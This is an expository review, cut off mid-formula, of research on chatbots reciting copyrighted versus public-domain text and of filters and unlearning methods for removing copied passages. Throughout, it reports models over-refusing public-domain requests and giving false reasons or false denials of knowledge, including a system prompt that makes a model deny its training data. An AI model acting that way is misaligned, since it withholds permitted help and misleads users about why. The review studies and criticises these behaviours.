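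Anthropic's filter was still running in November 2026. According to Anthropic's error guide for Claude Code, the program resends a request if the filter stops the answer early enough, and shows the "Output blocked" message only if the filter stops the second attempt too. This spares users some needless errors, but it also means there will be fewer complaints than blocked answers, because users don't see the message when the second attempt succeeds.

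## Controlled tests of chat models on protected and public-domain texts

Researchers can test whether a chatbot takes account of copyright or avoids reciting anything at all by asking it for protected and public-domain texts with identically worded requests. A complaint about one blocked passage lacks this comparison, so it can't show which is happening. A model that withholds *Harry Potter* but recites Dickens is probably distinguishing between them, whereas one that withholds both is over-refusing. Two teams ran tests like this in 2024. Companies have since released several generations of newer models, so the results describe only how chatbots behaved then.

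### A threshold borrowed from German law

Mueller, Görge and colleagues, in *LLMs and Memorization* (2024), compared seven chat models under European copyright law. Because that law sets no length below which anyone may copy, they borrowed a threshold from Germany's Copyright Service Provider Act. The Act helps implement Article 17 of the EU copyright directive, which governs filters on uploads to large platforms. Under certain conditions, it presumes that a user who uploads up to 160 characters of someone else's text (about 28 English words) is acting lawfully.

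The Act covers platforms, not chatbots, and a passage too long for the presumption can still be lawful. The team's "potential copyright infringements" are therefore long copies that may or may not be unlawful. A match above the 160-character threshold is still good evidence of memorisation, because earlier research on newspaper articles had found no chance matches longer than about 100 characters.

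The matching was fuzzy, so a word could be missing, added or changed if the two words before it matched. For example, "one green apple" matches "one green banana" but not "two green bananas". This allowed for differences between British and American spelling and between editions. Fuzzy matching found 31,747 long matches, compared with 20,811 for exact matching. The team read the most doubtful matches and judged them all to be real copies.

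The test used 20 protected books and 20 public-domain books, all popular and originally in English. A book counted as public domain if its author died before 1954, since European copyright lasts 70 years after the author's death. This rule doesn't apply in the United States, where some books by authors who died around 1950 are still protected. If the sample included any of these, a few apparent mistakes may have been correct for American users.

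The researchers wrote 29 prompt templates, most of them resembling requests from someone writing an essay. One asked for a book's full first chapter, and another for the passage that introduces a character. All asked for as much text as possible, to create a conflict between helping the user and respecting copyright. Eight were attempts to get around safeguards, so the copying figures don't come only from ordinary requests.

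### Copying, refusal and invention

To measure copying, Mueller and colleagues added up the characters in all matches longer than 160 characters and divided the total by the number of books. They also labelled at least 260 answers by hand for each model and each group of books. Each pair of figures in the table lists protected books first, then public-domain books.

| Model | Characters copied per book | Answers that refused | Answers with invented text |
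|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 775 / 33,034 | 74% / 19% | 4% / 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62 / 2,716 | 96% / 91% | 2% / 1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 697 / 1,899 | 44% / 12% | 31% / 39% |
| Vicuna (13B) | 522 / 3,447 | 0% / 0% | 61% / 34% |
| Alpaca (7B) | 4 / 159 | 0% / 0% | 62% / 52% |
| Luminous (70B) | 6 / 218 | 36% / 33% | 33% / 36% |
| OpenGPT-X (7B) | 0.3 / 0 | 4% / 5% | 75% / 68% |

GPT-4 distinguished best between protected and public-domain books. It copied a long passage in 7% of its answers about protected books and 59% of those about public-domain books. But it refused on copyright grounds in 18% of its answers about public-domain books. It sometimes gave users a false reason, claiming that a book was still protected while stating the correct publication date, which was enough to show that the copyright had expired.

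GPT-3.5 refused nearly every request. For public-domain books, 35% of its answers were refusals that cited copyright, and another 56% were refusals that gave a different reason or none. This second category includes blank answers, which Luminous often gave, and would presumably also include false denials such as "I don't have the text of that book", so the study can't provide a rate of false denials.

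Mueller and colleagues normally gave each answer one label, and copying took priority over refusal. When they allowed several labels in a smaller sample, GPT-4 claimed to refuse but still copied a long passage in about 3% of cases. About a tenth of the answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2 about protected books were more useful, combining a refusal with a summary or other help.

GPT-4 also occasionally began a protected passage and stopped after a few words, which the researchers attributed to a filter. They found only seven examples in the November 2023 version, but said the pattern had been common in the June version. Users noticed ChatGPT breaking off the "Litany Against Fear" that same June.

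### Specificity as a ratio

A model can copy little protected text because it holds back or because it can't recite much of anything. To separate these cases, Mueller and colleagues used public-domain books as a baseline. Their measure of specificity, which they call the copyright discrimination ratio, is:

ratio = characters copied per protected book / characters copied per public-domain book

A low ratio means the model copies much less from protected books than from public-domain books. Llama 2's ratio is 697 / 1,899, or 0.37. GPT-4 has a ratio of 0.023, so it copied about 43 characters of public-domain text for every character of protected text.

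GPT-3.5 also scored 0.023, despite refusing 91% of requests for public-domain books. The ratio reflects only the text a model outputs, so a model can score well while being useless to someone who wants a page of *Moby Dick*. GPT-4 was more selective, refusing requests for protected books 55 percentage points more often than requests for public-domain ones, compared with only 5 points for GPT-3.5.

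The two models reached the same score in different ways. Between June and November 2023, GPT-4's copying from protected books fell by about three-quarters, while its copying from public-domain books rose by 42%. GPT-3.5's copying fell for both, by 98% for protected books and 89% for public-domain books. A company that tracked only the ratio would have counted both updates as successes.

Alpaca had the lowest ratio, 0.022, but refused no requests in the labelled sample. The researchers think this small model had mostly memorised very popular public-domain texts. Such texts probably appear more often in training data, so a ratio below 1 is likely even for a model with no copyright safeguards. The researchers acknowledge that a low ratio doesn't prove that a model withholds protected text, and they always interpret it alongside the amount copied. Detecting over-refusal also requires the refusal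 rate for public-domain text.

### SHIELD and works with mixed status

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SHIELD*, ran a broader test with five collections of well-known texts:

- 50 best-selling books that are protected in most countries
- 100 books that are in the public domain in most countries
- 20 books that are protected in some countries but not in others
- the lyrics of 100 protected songs with very high numbers of streams on Spotify
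- 100 famous English poems in the public domain

*Gone with the Wind* (1936) is one of the 20 books with mixed status. Margaret Mitchell died in 1949, so British readers have been free to copy the novel since 2020, but it is protected in the United States until the end of 2031. Liu and colleagues left open what a model should do with such books, but suggested that companies could adjust access based on the user's location, as Netflix does with films.

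The researchers asked the models for the first 100 words of a book or the full text of a song or poem, and also tried a second style of prompt. The table averages the results from both styles. The last column gives the average length of the longest unbroken run of words that an answer shared with the original book.

| Model | Refused protected books / lyrics | Refused public-domain books / poems | Longest run, protected / public-domain books |
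|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75% / 87% | 75% / 81% | 3 / 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% / 2.5% | 17% / 14.5% | 7 / 11 |
| Gemini Pro | 3% / 4.5% | 3.5% / 0.5% | 6 / 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% / 48% | 3.5% / 3.5% | 11 / 54 |
| GPT-4o | 49% / 58.5% | 2% / 1.5% | 5 / 59 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 4% / 1% | 3.5% / 2% | 4 / 5 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 5% / 3% | 4% / 1.5% | 8 / 20 |
| Mistral (7B) | 1% / 1% | 1% / 1.5% | 3 / 4 |

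*SHIELD* opens with an example of each kind of error. Llama 3 produced the first line of the first *Harry Potter* novel, which is protected. Claude 3 refused to give the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* (1859), calling it "a direct copy of copyrighted material". Gemini 1.5 Pro made both kinds of error. It refused none of the prompts about protected books, and one of its responses matched 65 consecutive words of the original text, yet it refused 17% of the prompts about public-domain books.

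Google's recitation filter might explain this odd pattern. Liu and colleagues counted answers blocked by a company's filter as refusals. A filter that stops long matches regardless of copyright would stop more public-domain text, because models recite more of it. This is a guess, since the results don't separate blocked answers from refusals by the model.

Claude 3 Haiku refused every direct request for the opening of a book, whether the book was protected or in the public domain. A test that used only protected books would have given it a perfect score. GPT-4o was much better at telling protected books from public-domain ones, though it still sometimes copied long protected passages.

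The refusal measure is crude. Software looked for set phrases, including "I will not provide", "I do not have the information" and "Here is a summary of", so an open refusal, a possible false denial and a helpful summary could all count as the same result. That is acceptable for measuring how often a model withholds text, but it does not show whether the model was honest.

GPT-3.5 refused 3.5% of prompts about public-domain books in this test, compared with 91% in the study by Mueller and colleagues. The teams may have tested different versions, and 100 words is a smaller request than a whole chapter. Either way, it makes little sense to quote a refusal rate for GPT-3.5 without giving the version and the prompt.

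### A defence that checks copyright status

Liu and colleagues also built a defence with the same name, SHIELD. A detector checks the prompt for titles, authors and runs of words that match stored copies of protected works. If it finds a match, a second program checks the work's status in Project Gutenberg, a free library of public-domain books, and queries a search-based AI service if the work isn't there. If the work is protected, the system gives the model examples of how to respond, such as declining to quote *Harry Potter* but answering a question about who Harry's best friend is.

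With this defence, GPT-4o's refusal rate for protected books rose from 49% to 100%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 0% to 92%. Refusing was also quicker than reciting. Llama 3 took 43% as long to answer when the system checked the prompt before the model began generating text.

Results for public-domain texts didn't change, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that the defence causes no additional over-refusal. But the detector stored only the protected works, so a request for Dickens matched nothing and never reached the status check. A better test would include public-domain works in the detector's collection and measure how often the check clears them. The defence also didn't reduce existing over-refusal, and Claude 3 Haiku still refused 75% of prompts about public-domain books.

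Errors in the status check could lead models to refuse requests for public-domain text. When the researchers deliberately told three models that public-domain books were protected, Llama 2 refused 64% of the time, Llama 3 96% and Mistral 100%. The models accepted the claim, so if the checker made an error, the model would give it as a false reason in its answer. Such errors are easy to make. The researchers' own legal notes gave 1924 as the US public-domain cut-off, which was five years out of date when they published.

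The defence also made most of the models refuse requests for all 20 books that are protected in some countries but in the public domain in others. With these models, a British reader who asked for a page of *Gone with the Wind* would get a refusal based on another country's law.

### What an answer reveals about the model's knowledge

Both studies measured what models output, so they provide only indirect evidence about what the models had memorised. Claude 3 Haiku's refusals, for instance, don't show whether it could have recited *A Tale of Two Cities*. It may have been able to but unwilling, despite saying "I cannot reproduce". If it was unable to, copyright was not the reason, and the refusal gave the user a misleading impression of what the model knew.

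Low copying is just as hard to interpret without a baseline. Mistral rarely refused anything, and its longest matching runs averaged three or four words for both protected and public-domain books, most likely because it had memorised little of either. OpenGPT-X copied almost nothing, probably for the same reason, since its developers had trained it mostly on heavily filtered web text.

The results for public-domain books suggest that the models invented passages because they failed to recall the real text, rather than to avoid copying it. Luminous and Llama 2 invented text slightly more often for public-domain books than for protected ones, even though copyright was no reason to avoid the real words. Alpaca and OpenGPT-X invented text for more than half of the requests in both groups. Vicuna's results are less clear, because it invented text for 61% of the requests about protected books and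 34% of those about public-domain books, but it may have recalled the public-domain books better.

The cause of an invented passage makes little difference to the user. Mueller and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination only if it implied that it contained the book's actual words, so a student could have copied any of these inventions into an essay as a quotation. In the researchers' legal assessment, a wholly invented passage copies nothing, although it might violate the author's personality rights. A model could therefore do well on copyright compliance by inventing passages instead of reproducing them.

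*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* tested 13 models directly for memorisation. Tests like these could show what a model has memorised before researchers interpret its refusal.

### Copying in ordinary writing

Few people ask a chatbot to recite a chapter, so it also matters how much existing text ordinary answers contain. Aerni and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta with 3,696 prompts across 15 kinds of writing. The prompts asked for pieces such as a satire about bad coffee, a travel post about Rwanda and a tutorial on changing a tyre. The team searched 10 terabytes of web text for runs of at least 50 characters from the answers, leaving out refusals and discounting words that came from the prompt.

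The share of text inside such runs ranged from about 7% for Gemini to more than 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Explanatory writing produced at least three times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopedia entries averaged over 27%. Memorisation accounts for some of the overlap. When models wrote about news events from before the end of their training data, the overlap was almost twice as high as for later events.

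As a baseline, Aerni and colleagues used stories, film reviews and simple explanations that people had posted online after the models' training ended. More than half of the texts in each group contained no matching run. The film reviews still averaged over 7% matching text, because some reviewers had plagiarised. Of the 135 reviews that were at least 80% copied, 101 were copied from older reviews on the same site.

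Only about 2.5% of the models' answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. A filter with a threshold of 150 or 200 characters would therefore not interrupt most ordinary prose. It would probably interrupt tutorials more often, because most of the longest matches contained code. One of the longest matches without code was a 1,170-character passage from Wikipedia's article on black holes, which anyone may reuse with credit.

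The team also tested whether instructions could reduce copying. Anthropic's standard system prompt for Claude, which didn't ask for originality, reduced it a little. A prompt that specifically discouraged copying from the internet lowered the overlap for Llama 3.1 from about 16% to 6%, and for the GPT and Claude models by at least three percentage points. Some answers still contained copied passages of 600 to 700 characters, so such a prompt is useful to someone who wants fresh wording but can't replace a check for long copies.

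*LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) points out that overlap measures may count a paraphrase as new text, so less overlap doesn't necessarily mean more original ideas. The overlap study also didn't sort matches by copyright status, so it can't show how much of the overlap was protected or whether the models treated protected text differently.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) provides limited evidence about newer models. It had GPT models, including GPT-6-sol, write research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. The generated papers didn't reproduce the originals, some of which were probably in the training data. But academic papers are a narrow sample, and each probably appears online far less often than a hit song.

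### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated either of the 2024 comparisons on models released in 2025 or 2026. *Bridging the Copyright Gap* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the closest later test, asked 12 models to repeat, extract, paraphrase or translate the text in images of protected books, news articles, lyrics and software documentation. When the images had no copyright notice, GPT-4o refused 91% of requests to repeat the text, Claude 3.7 refused 22% and Gemini 2.0 refused almost none.

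The models could see the text, so these results don't measure memorisation, but they do show that the models refuse some useful work. GPT-4o refused 95% of translation requests. Xu and colleagues count this as good compliance, but it wouldn't help a reader who wants to understand a foreign news article. The team also tried harmless requests, but it highlights the results for its own defence, which refused none of them. Those results don't show how often the 12 models would refuse public-domain text without the defence.

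GPT-4o's caution with images was not typical. *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?* (2024), an earlier study of text-only models, found that many popular models ignored copyright notices in user-supplied material.

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) gave AI agents commercial jobs, such as building a website, with both protected and public-domain material available. The agents sometimes chose the protected works. This tests legal judgement, but not whether a chatbot will quote a poem. *CopyShield* (2026) compares defences on two small models, using five public-domain novels as stand-ins for protected books. That makes the test easy to share, but it can't show whether a model distinguishes protected books from public-domain ones.

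The most recent evidence of over-refusal concerns style. The Next Web (2026) describes an audit of five chatbots, published on 15 July, in which ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but agreed to imitate dead ones. By 27 July, reporters found that it also avoided requests to imitate dead authors, including Charles Dickens, whose works are in the public domain. Asked for a mystery in the style of Agatha Christie, it replied that her works were still under copyright. Many of her books are, but copyright protects an author's words, not a general style.

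## Experiments comparing ways to remove copied text

Researchers who run open models can add one safeguard at a time and measure what it removes and what it damages. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial chatbot. Commercial matching services mostly block or label a copied passage, but several of the experimental methods change its wording instead. Rewording can save an answer that a filter would have blocked, but it can also make the answer wrong.

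In an invented example, a model has memorised a copyrighted news article in which a mayor says, "We will not close the library, and anyone who says otherwise has not read the budget." A user asks for the mayor's exact words. Each method handles this quotation differently.

### Blocking a copy one token at a time

A simple filter discards any answer that contains a copy and has the model try again. If the model assigns very high probability to a memorised passage, it may produce the same passage every time, leaving the user with no answer. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduced an alternative called MemFree, which acts while the model is generating.

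Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete an n-gram found in an index of training text. If it would, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another. MemFree needs to check only the n-gram that ends in the new token, because it has already checked the earlier ones.

Ippolito and colleagues set n to 10. If we ignore the quotation marks and count each word and the comma in the mayor's sentence as one token, the tenth token is "who". MemFree blocks it, and the model might produce "that" instead. Too few tokens remain for another ten-token match, so the rest of the sentence goes through unchanged. The user reads, "We will not close the library, and anyone that says otherwise has not read the budget." No ten-token run matches the article, but the answer is still very nearly a copy.

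The researchers tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte dataset. They prompted the models with the beginnings of passages from the Pile. The largest model, with six billion parameters, reproduced more than 12,000 passages word for word without MemFree and four with it. Those four had each appeared fewer than ten times in the training data, and the index held only n-grams that appeared at least ten times. Leaving out rarer n-grams is reasonable because models mostly memorise repeated text, and it kept the index to 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 40.5 for every n-gram in the data.

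Near-copies were much harder to remove. Ippolito and colleagues compared the models' output with the original passages using BLEU, which scores overlap in short word sequences from 0 to 1, and counted anything above 0.75 as approximate memorisation. With MemFree on, the average score was still about 0.6, and some answers differed from the original in only a few tokens. A reader would consider many of these copied. The researchers concluded that blocking exact copies is necessary but doesn't prevent a model from revealing what it has memorised.

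MemFree is fast. It took about 50 milliseconds to look up 10,000 n-grams on one processor core, and most 50-token answers needed fewer than five changes. The loss of accuracy is harder to judge, partly because the index sometimes returns false matches.

### Why a compact index reports false matches

Searching hundreds of gigabytes of text before every token would be too slow, so MemFree stores its n-grams in a Bloom filter, a compact index that Burton Bloom described in 1970.

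A Bloom filter is a row of m bits that all start at 0. To store an n-gram, the software runs it through k hash functions, each of which turns the text into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an n-gram, the software checks its k positions. If any bit is 0, the n-gram was never stored. If all are 1, it was probably stored, but the match may be false because other n-grams may have set the same bits.

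After the software has stored N items, the false-match rate is approximately:

f = (1 − e^(−kN/m))^k

With 10 bits per item and 7 hash functions, kN/m is 0.7. About half the bits are then 1, so the chance that all seven positions hold a 1 is about 0.5⁷, or 0.8%. Ippolito and colleagues also used 7 hash functions and report a false-positive rate of about 1%.

A rate of 0.8% is low for one lookup, but a filter makes a lookup at nearly every position in an answer. The chance of at least one false match in 500 lookups is:

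1 − 0.992⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

If a filter stopped an answer at the first match, it would interrupt almost every answer of that length, including entirely original ones. Requiring a run of matches prevents most of these interruptions. If false matches occur independently, the chance of finding two in a row somewhere in 500 lookups is about 3%. For three in a row, it is about 0.03%, or one answer in 4,000. A real copy produces a run because each step along the copied passage gives another stored n-gram. However, the filter misses copies too short to produce the full run.

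MemFree can't wait for several matches in a row before it acts, because it is meant to stop the first matching n-gram from being completed. At a false-match rate of 0.8% per token, a 50-token answer has about a one-in-three chance of at least one unnecessary change. The model can often use a harmless synonym instead, but not when the barred token is part of a name or a number.

Filters can also block legitimate text when a match is real. Ippolito and colleagues checked how often the reference answers from a range of standard tests would trigger the filter. Among summaries of US bills, 89% contained at least one match, compared with only 1% for one set of short factual answers. Some of the matches in the bill summaries were false, but others were phrases such as "Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974", the official name of a law, which anyone may use.

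Russian text did worst, with matches in 99.6% of reference answers in one test. GPT-Neo's vocabulary is based on English, so it splits a Russian word into many tokens, and a ten-token run may cover only a word or two. A company that chose its threshold using English text could therefore block ordinary phrases in other languages without noticing.

### Eight methods compared

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested MemFree and seven other methods in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, using a benchmark called CoTaEval. They wanted to know whether a company could respond to a copyright complaint by stopping a model from reproducing particular works without removing its knowledge of the facts in them. Copyright does not protect facts, so a model that can't reproduce an article may still say what happened.

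Two of the methods don't need a list of protected works. One uses a system prompt with an instruction not to copy. The other, top-k perturbation, adds random noise to the scores of the most likely next tokens.

R-CAD, like MemFree, uses a list of protected works. It finds the article that the model may be copying and calculates each token's score twice, once with the article in the prompt and once without:

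new score = (1 + α) × score without article − α × score with article

Suppose α is 3, the value Wei and colleagues used, and "library" scores 2 without the mayor's article and 5 with it. Its new score is −7, so the model will probably choose another token. A token that scores 2 both times keeps that score. R-CAD therefore steers the model away from whatever the article makes more likely, which can include the facts as well as the wording.

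The remaining four are forms of unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain texts. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step, so the model becomes less likely to produce the articles' words. Gradient difference does this and also trains the model on texts it should keep. KL minimisation keeps the model's predictions on those other texts close to its earlier ones. Preference optimisation, in the version tested here, trains the model to respond to the blocked material with "I don't know".

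The researchers trained Llama 2 7B-chat further on CNN articles until it had memorised many of them, then tried to block 1,000 of the articles. They measured copying in eight ways, from the longest shared sequence to similarity of meaning, and combined the results into a win rate, which is how often a method copied less than another method picked at random. They tested general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10. They also asked 500 factual questions about the blocked articles and scored the answers by their word overlap with the correct ones.

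| Method | Win rate on copying | MMLU | MT-Bench | Facts from blocked articles | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 35.3 | 4.7 | 40.5 | 1.00 |
| System prompt | 54.1% | 34.0 | 4.4 | 33.4 | 1.00 |
| Top-k perturbation | 28.9% | 14.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.99 |
| MemFree (n = 6) | 24.8% | 35.3 | 4.7 | 36.2 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 35.3 | 4.7 | 40.5 | 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent | 30.3% | 27.9 | 3.3 | 26.9 | 1.00 |
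| Gradient difference | 64.1% | 15.8 | 1.5 | 16.9 | 1.00 |
| KL minimisation | 61.4% | 17.6 | 1.5 | 16.9 | 1.00 |
| Preference optimisation | 66.2% | 33.1 | 2.4 | 28.3 | 1.00 |

No method did well on everything. The three that reduced copying most were all forms of unlearning, and all three badly damaged the model's ability to hold a conversation and removed facts it was supposed to keep. After gradient difference, the model's score on articles that nobody had asked to block fell from 40.6 to 16.2, slightly lower than its score on the blocked ones. Tuning each unlearning method would also take about 30 hours of processor time. That is a lot if new complaints keep arriving, and adding an article to a Bloom filter is much easier.

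R-CAD appeared to lose no facts in the main test only because it rarely found a matching article for the factual questions and so left the answers alone. When the researchers made sure that it found the right article every time, the score dropped from 40.5 to 5.7. R-CAD also nearly halved the model's speed.

MemFree reduced copying only slightly in this test. It did better when the researchers put the protected article in the prompt, as a search tool might, raising the larger Llama 2 model's win rate from 16% to 63%. In a separate test on the smaller model, setting n to 24 preserved all the measured facts but reduced copying much less than setting it to 6.

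At n = 6, MemFree would block "library", the sixth token of the mayor's quotation. If the model wrote "museum" instead, the user would read a promise the mayor never made.

### Errors that the scores barely register

Wei and colleagues found real examples of this problem. In a news report about a storm, MemFree changed "The 2008 Atlantic hurricane season" to "The 200 Atlantic hurricane season". A reader would probably spot that mistake. But the same answer gave the rainfall forecast for most of Belize as 15 inches instead of 10, and a reader would need the original article to catch that error.

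In another example, the model had correctly worked out that a company spent $12,000 over two years. With MemFree, it wrote "$12,00". The AI model that graded the conversation lowered the score only from 10 to 9. Average scores can therefore stay almost level while individual answers become wrong, which is a good reason to be cautious about MemFree's unchanged MT-Bench result.

A system prompt doesn't alter individual words, but it can produce strange explanations. When asked to continue a news article, the Llama 2 model reasonably declined and cited its policy on news content. It then added, "I can only respond as an AI assistant in a fictional context," though no such restriction existed. The answer scored perfectly on the copying measures because it shared no long sequence with the article.

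### Methods that tell the model to deny knowledge

Preference optimisation had the best win rate on copying, but it trains the model to give an answer that may be false. If a user asks for the mayor's words and the model replies "I don't know", the reply is true only if the training removed the article from the model's weights, and it is a false denial if the training only made the article less likely to appear. Wei and colleagues warn that unlearning can't guarantee that a model will never produce the text again, so a company using this method couldn't be sure whether the reply was true.

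Training the model to say "I can't quote that article" would avoid the problem, and there is no obvious reason it would protect the article any less. Training it to say "I don't know" makes more sense for unlearning in general, where the aim is to imitate a model that never saw the text. It is poorly suited to copyright, because the company needs the model to withhold the wording, not to appear ignorant.

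One of the six system prompts that Wei and colleagues tried has a similar flaw. It came from Databricks' open model DBRX and told the model that it was "not trained on copyrighted books, song lyrics, poems, video transcripts, or news articles" and that it should not disclose details of its training data. A model that follows this prompt will deny that a novel was in its training data, whether or not it was.

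On DBRX itself, this prompt raised the win rate on copying from 28% to 38%, while a plainer prompt from Microsoft's Bing Chat made almost no difference. But the DBRX prompt also told the model to withhold lyrics, poems and news articles and to send users elsewhere for them. That instruction could easily account for the whole improvement, so the result is not evidence that the denial helped.

### Detecting, rewriting and sometimes giving up

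Because MemFree works on one token at a time, it can't reorganise a sentence to avoid a copied phrase. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, tried rewriting the whole answer instead. Their system, BloomScrub, has four steps:

1. **Detection.** A Bloom filter stores every 25-character string in a collection of protected texts. The software moves through the model's answer one character at a time and looks up each 25-character string. It joins consecutive matches into a single quotation, so a run of k matches means a quotation of 24 + k characters.
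2. **Rewriting.** If the longest quotation reaches a set limit, usually 50 characters, a second model paraphrases the answer. Its instructions include the longest copied passage, which it must rewrite completely.
3. **Repetition.** The software checks the new version and has it rewritten again if necessary, up to five times.
4. **Abstention.** If a long quotation remains, the system can replace the answer with "Sorry, I am unable to respond."

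A 50-character quotation requires 26 matches of 25-character strings in a row. Zhang and colleagues use the run of matches to measure a quotation's length, and it also makes an accidental detection almost impossible. However, a run doesn't prove that the words came from a single source, because the strings could come from different articles. The researchers consider this an advantage, since it helps them catch answers assembled from several shorter copied passages.

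The researchers tested BloomScrub on 28,000 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 CNN articles. For each collection, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the articles, then had it continue each one from the first 200 tokens. An ordinary copy of the same model did the rewriting. The table gives the share of answers with a quotation longer than 50 characters, then the share with one longer than 100.

| Method | *New York Times* | CNN |
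|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% / 20.0% | 58.3% / 22.7% |
| System prompt | 63.7% / 20.0% | 57.2% / 19.1% |
| MemFree (n = 6) | 33.4% / 0.7% | 24.1% / 2.9% |
| R-CAD | 55.0% / 13.2% | 43.6% / 13.0% |
| BloomScrub | 10.9% / 0.0% | 5.6% / 0.1% |
| BloomScrub with abstention | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

BloomScrub was clearly the best at removing long quotations. Telling the second model which passage to rewrite reduced the share of answers about the *Times* articles that still had a quotation of more than 50 characters from 16.8% to 10.9%.

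The DBRX system prompt did almost nothing to reduce copying. It told the model that it had never been trained on news articles, although the researchers had just trained it on some. They didn't measure whether the model repeated this false claim to users, which would have been a useful test of honesty.

### What the guarantee covers

The word "certified" in the paper's title means only that BloomScrub, with abstention on, guarantees that no answer contains an exact quotation of more than 50 characters from the indexed texts. The guarantee holds because a Bloom filter never misses a stored item, so every 25-character piece of a long quotation registers as a match.

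The guarantee applies only with abstention; without it, there are only the low rates in the table. Even with abstention, the guarantee doesn't cover texts missing from the index, quotations below the limit or close paraphrases, and it doesn't ensure that the rewritten answer is true. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing exact quotations isn't enough to rule out infringement.

Abstention makes the system less helpful. To bring the rate from 10.9% to zero, the system must have refused at least that share of requests about the *Times* articles, or roughly one in nine. These requests were designed to bring out copying, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. But a user who reads "Sorry, I am unable to respond" won't learn that a quotation was the problem or that a narrower question might work.

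Of the quotations remaining in the CNN test, 43% contained a name at least 30 characters long, so some of them had nothing to do with an author's style. "The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" is longer than 50 characters, so with abstention on, BloomScrub could refuse to answer a question because the answer was the church's name. With abstention off, the rewriting model can leave such names in place. MemFree lacks this flexibility and blocks the next token even in the middle of a name.

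### Does rewriting keep the facts?

Zhang and colleagues report that BloomScrub caused almost no loss of factual knowledge. On questions about the *Times* articles, the score went from 47.9% to 47.8%. However, the expected answers were no more than two or three words long, which is usually far too short to contain a 50-character quotation, so BloomScrub would have left them unchanged. The test is good evidence that BloomScrub doesn't alter short answers, but it provides very little evidence about the passages it rewrites.

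The scores for longer answers are more relevant. An AI judge compared each continuation with the real article and rated it from 1 to 5. On CNN articles, BloomScrub lowered the average rating for faithfulness from 2.8 to 2.5 and for avoiding made-up information from 2.9 to 2.5. These drops are modest, and the unfiltered answers weren't very accurate either.

In a more worrying example from the paper, the model's original answer described the trial of Ali Hassan al-Majid, the Iraqi official known as "Chemical Ali", and said his execution had been delayed "for political rather than legal reasons". After two rewrites, the answer called him a "chemical engineer", left out his name and attributed the delay partly to the complexity of the trials. It no longer mentioned the poison gas attack that had killed about 5,000 people, because the copied phrase was about that attack. The rewriting model had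 only the answer and the phrase, so it could not check its changes against the article.

In another example, the model with MemFree said that three doses of a vaccine were given over six weeks instead of six months, a potentially dangerous mistake. The filter may well have barred the correct word, because "months" would be the sixth token in "over a period of six months". With only a system prompt, the model gave the right interval.

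### A rewritten quotation can become a misquotation

The mayor's sentence is about 83 characters long without punctuation, so BloomScrub would find a run of about 59 matches and have it rewritten. The result might be:

The mayor said, "The library is staying open, and people who claim it isn't haven't looked at the budget."

The reworded quotation keeps the meaning and passes the filter, but the mayor never said those words, and the quotation marks would lead readers to think she did. A student who copied it into an essay would misquote her, and a journalist who printed it might have to publish a correction.

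BloomScrub seems to risk changing words inside quotation marks. This is an inference from how it works, since neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues measured how often any method does this. BloomScrub's instructions ask for different words and sentence structures and don't mention quotations, and its filter ignores punctuation when it looks for matches. The answers in these experiments also include direct speech, such as a quotation attributed to a named cancer specialist in MemFree's version of the vaccine story. The AI judge looks for made-up information, so it might mark an answer down for an altered quotation, but its ratings don't count misquotations separately.

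BloomScrub has no step for telling the reader that it has changed the wording, and MemFree doesn't add a notice either. In the al-Majid example, BloomScrub's second rewrite happened to begin with "Here's a paraphrased version of the text", but a company might remove that line to make the answer look tidier.

Rewriting can be more misleading than silent truncation because a rewritten quotation looks complete, while a sentence that breaks off halfway looks unfinished.

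For many users, none of this matters much. An accurate paraphrase is more useful than a refusal to someone who wants to know whether the library will close. The harm comes from presenting the paraphrase as a quotation, which should be fairly easy to avoid. The system could remove the quotation marks and write that the mayor denied any plan to close the library. It could also keep "We will not close the library", which at 29 characters is well within BloomScrub's limit, and paraphrase the rest. A short note that the wording has changed would help readers who need the original.

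### Newer methods and invented continuations

Later experiments have found similar trade-offs. *CopyShield* trained Llama 3.1 8B on five novels until it had memorised long passages, then compared three defences. Without any defence, the model's continuations reproduced about 26% of the original words. Contrastive decoding, which subtracts the predictions of a small model trained on the same novels, reduced this only to 19–20%, even at its strongest setting. Preference training reduced it to 0.2%, but 58% of the model's answers to simple factual questions then fell into repetitive loops. With Mistral 7B, 10–14% of answers did so, which shows that the damage depends heavily on the model. The third defence detects likely copying from the model's internal activations, an approach that *SCOPE* (2025) also uses.

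Unlearning may have improved since CoTaEval. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested negative preference optimisation, an unlearning method that Wei and colleagues had left out. The method eliminated exact matches with the texts the model was meant to forget in both languages tested. The model still reproduced much of the text it was meant to keep.

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, avoid the need for an index of protected works. They combine an ordinary model with a "safe" one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, the probability of a token is proportional to:

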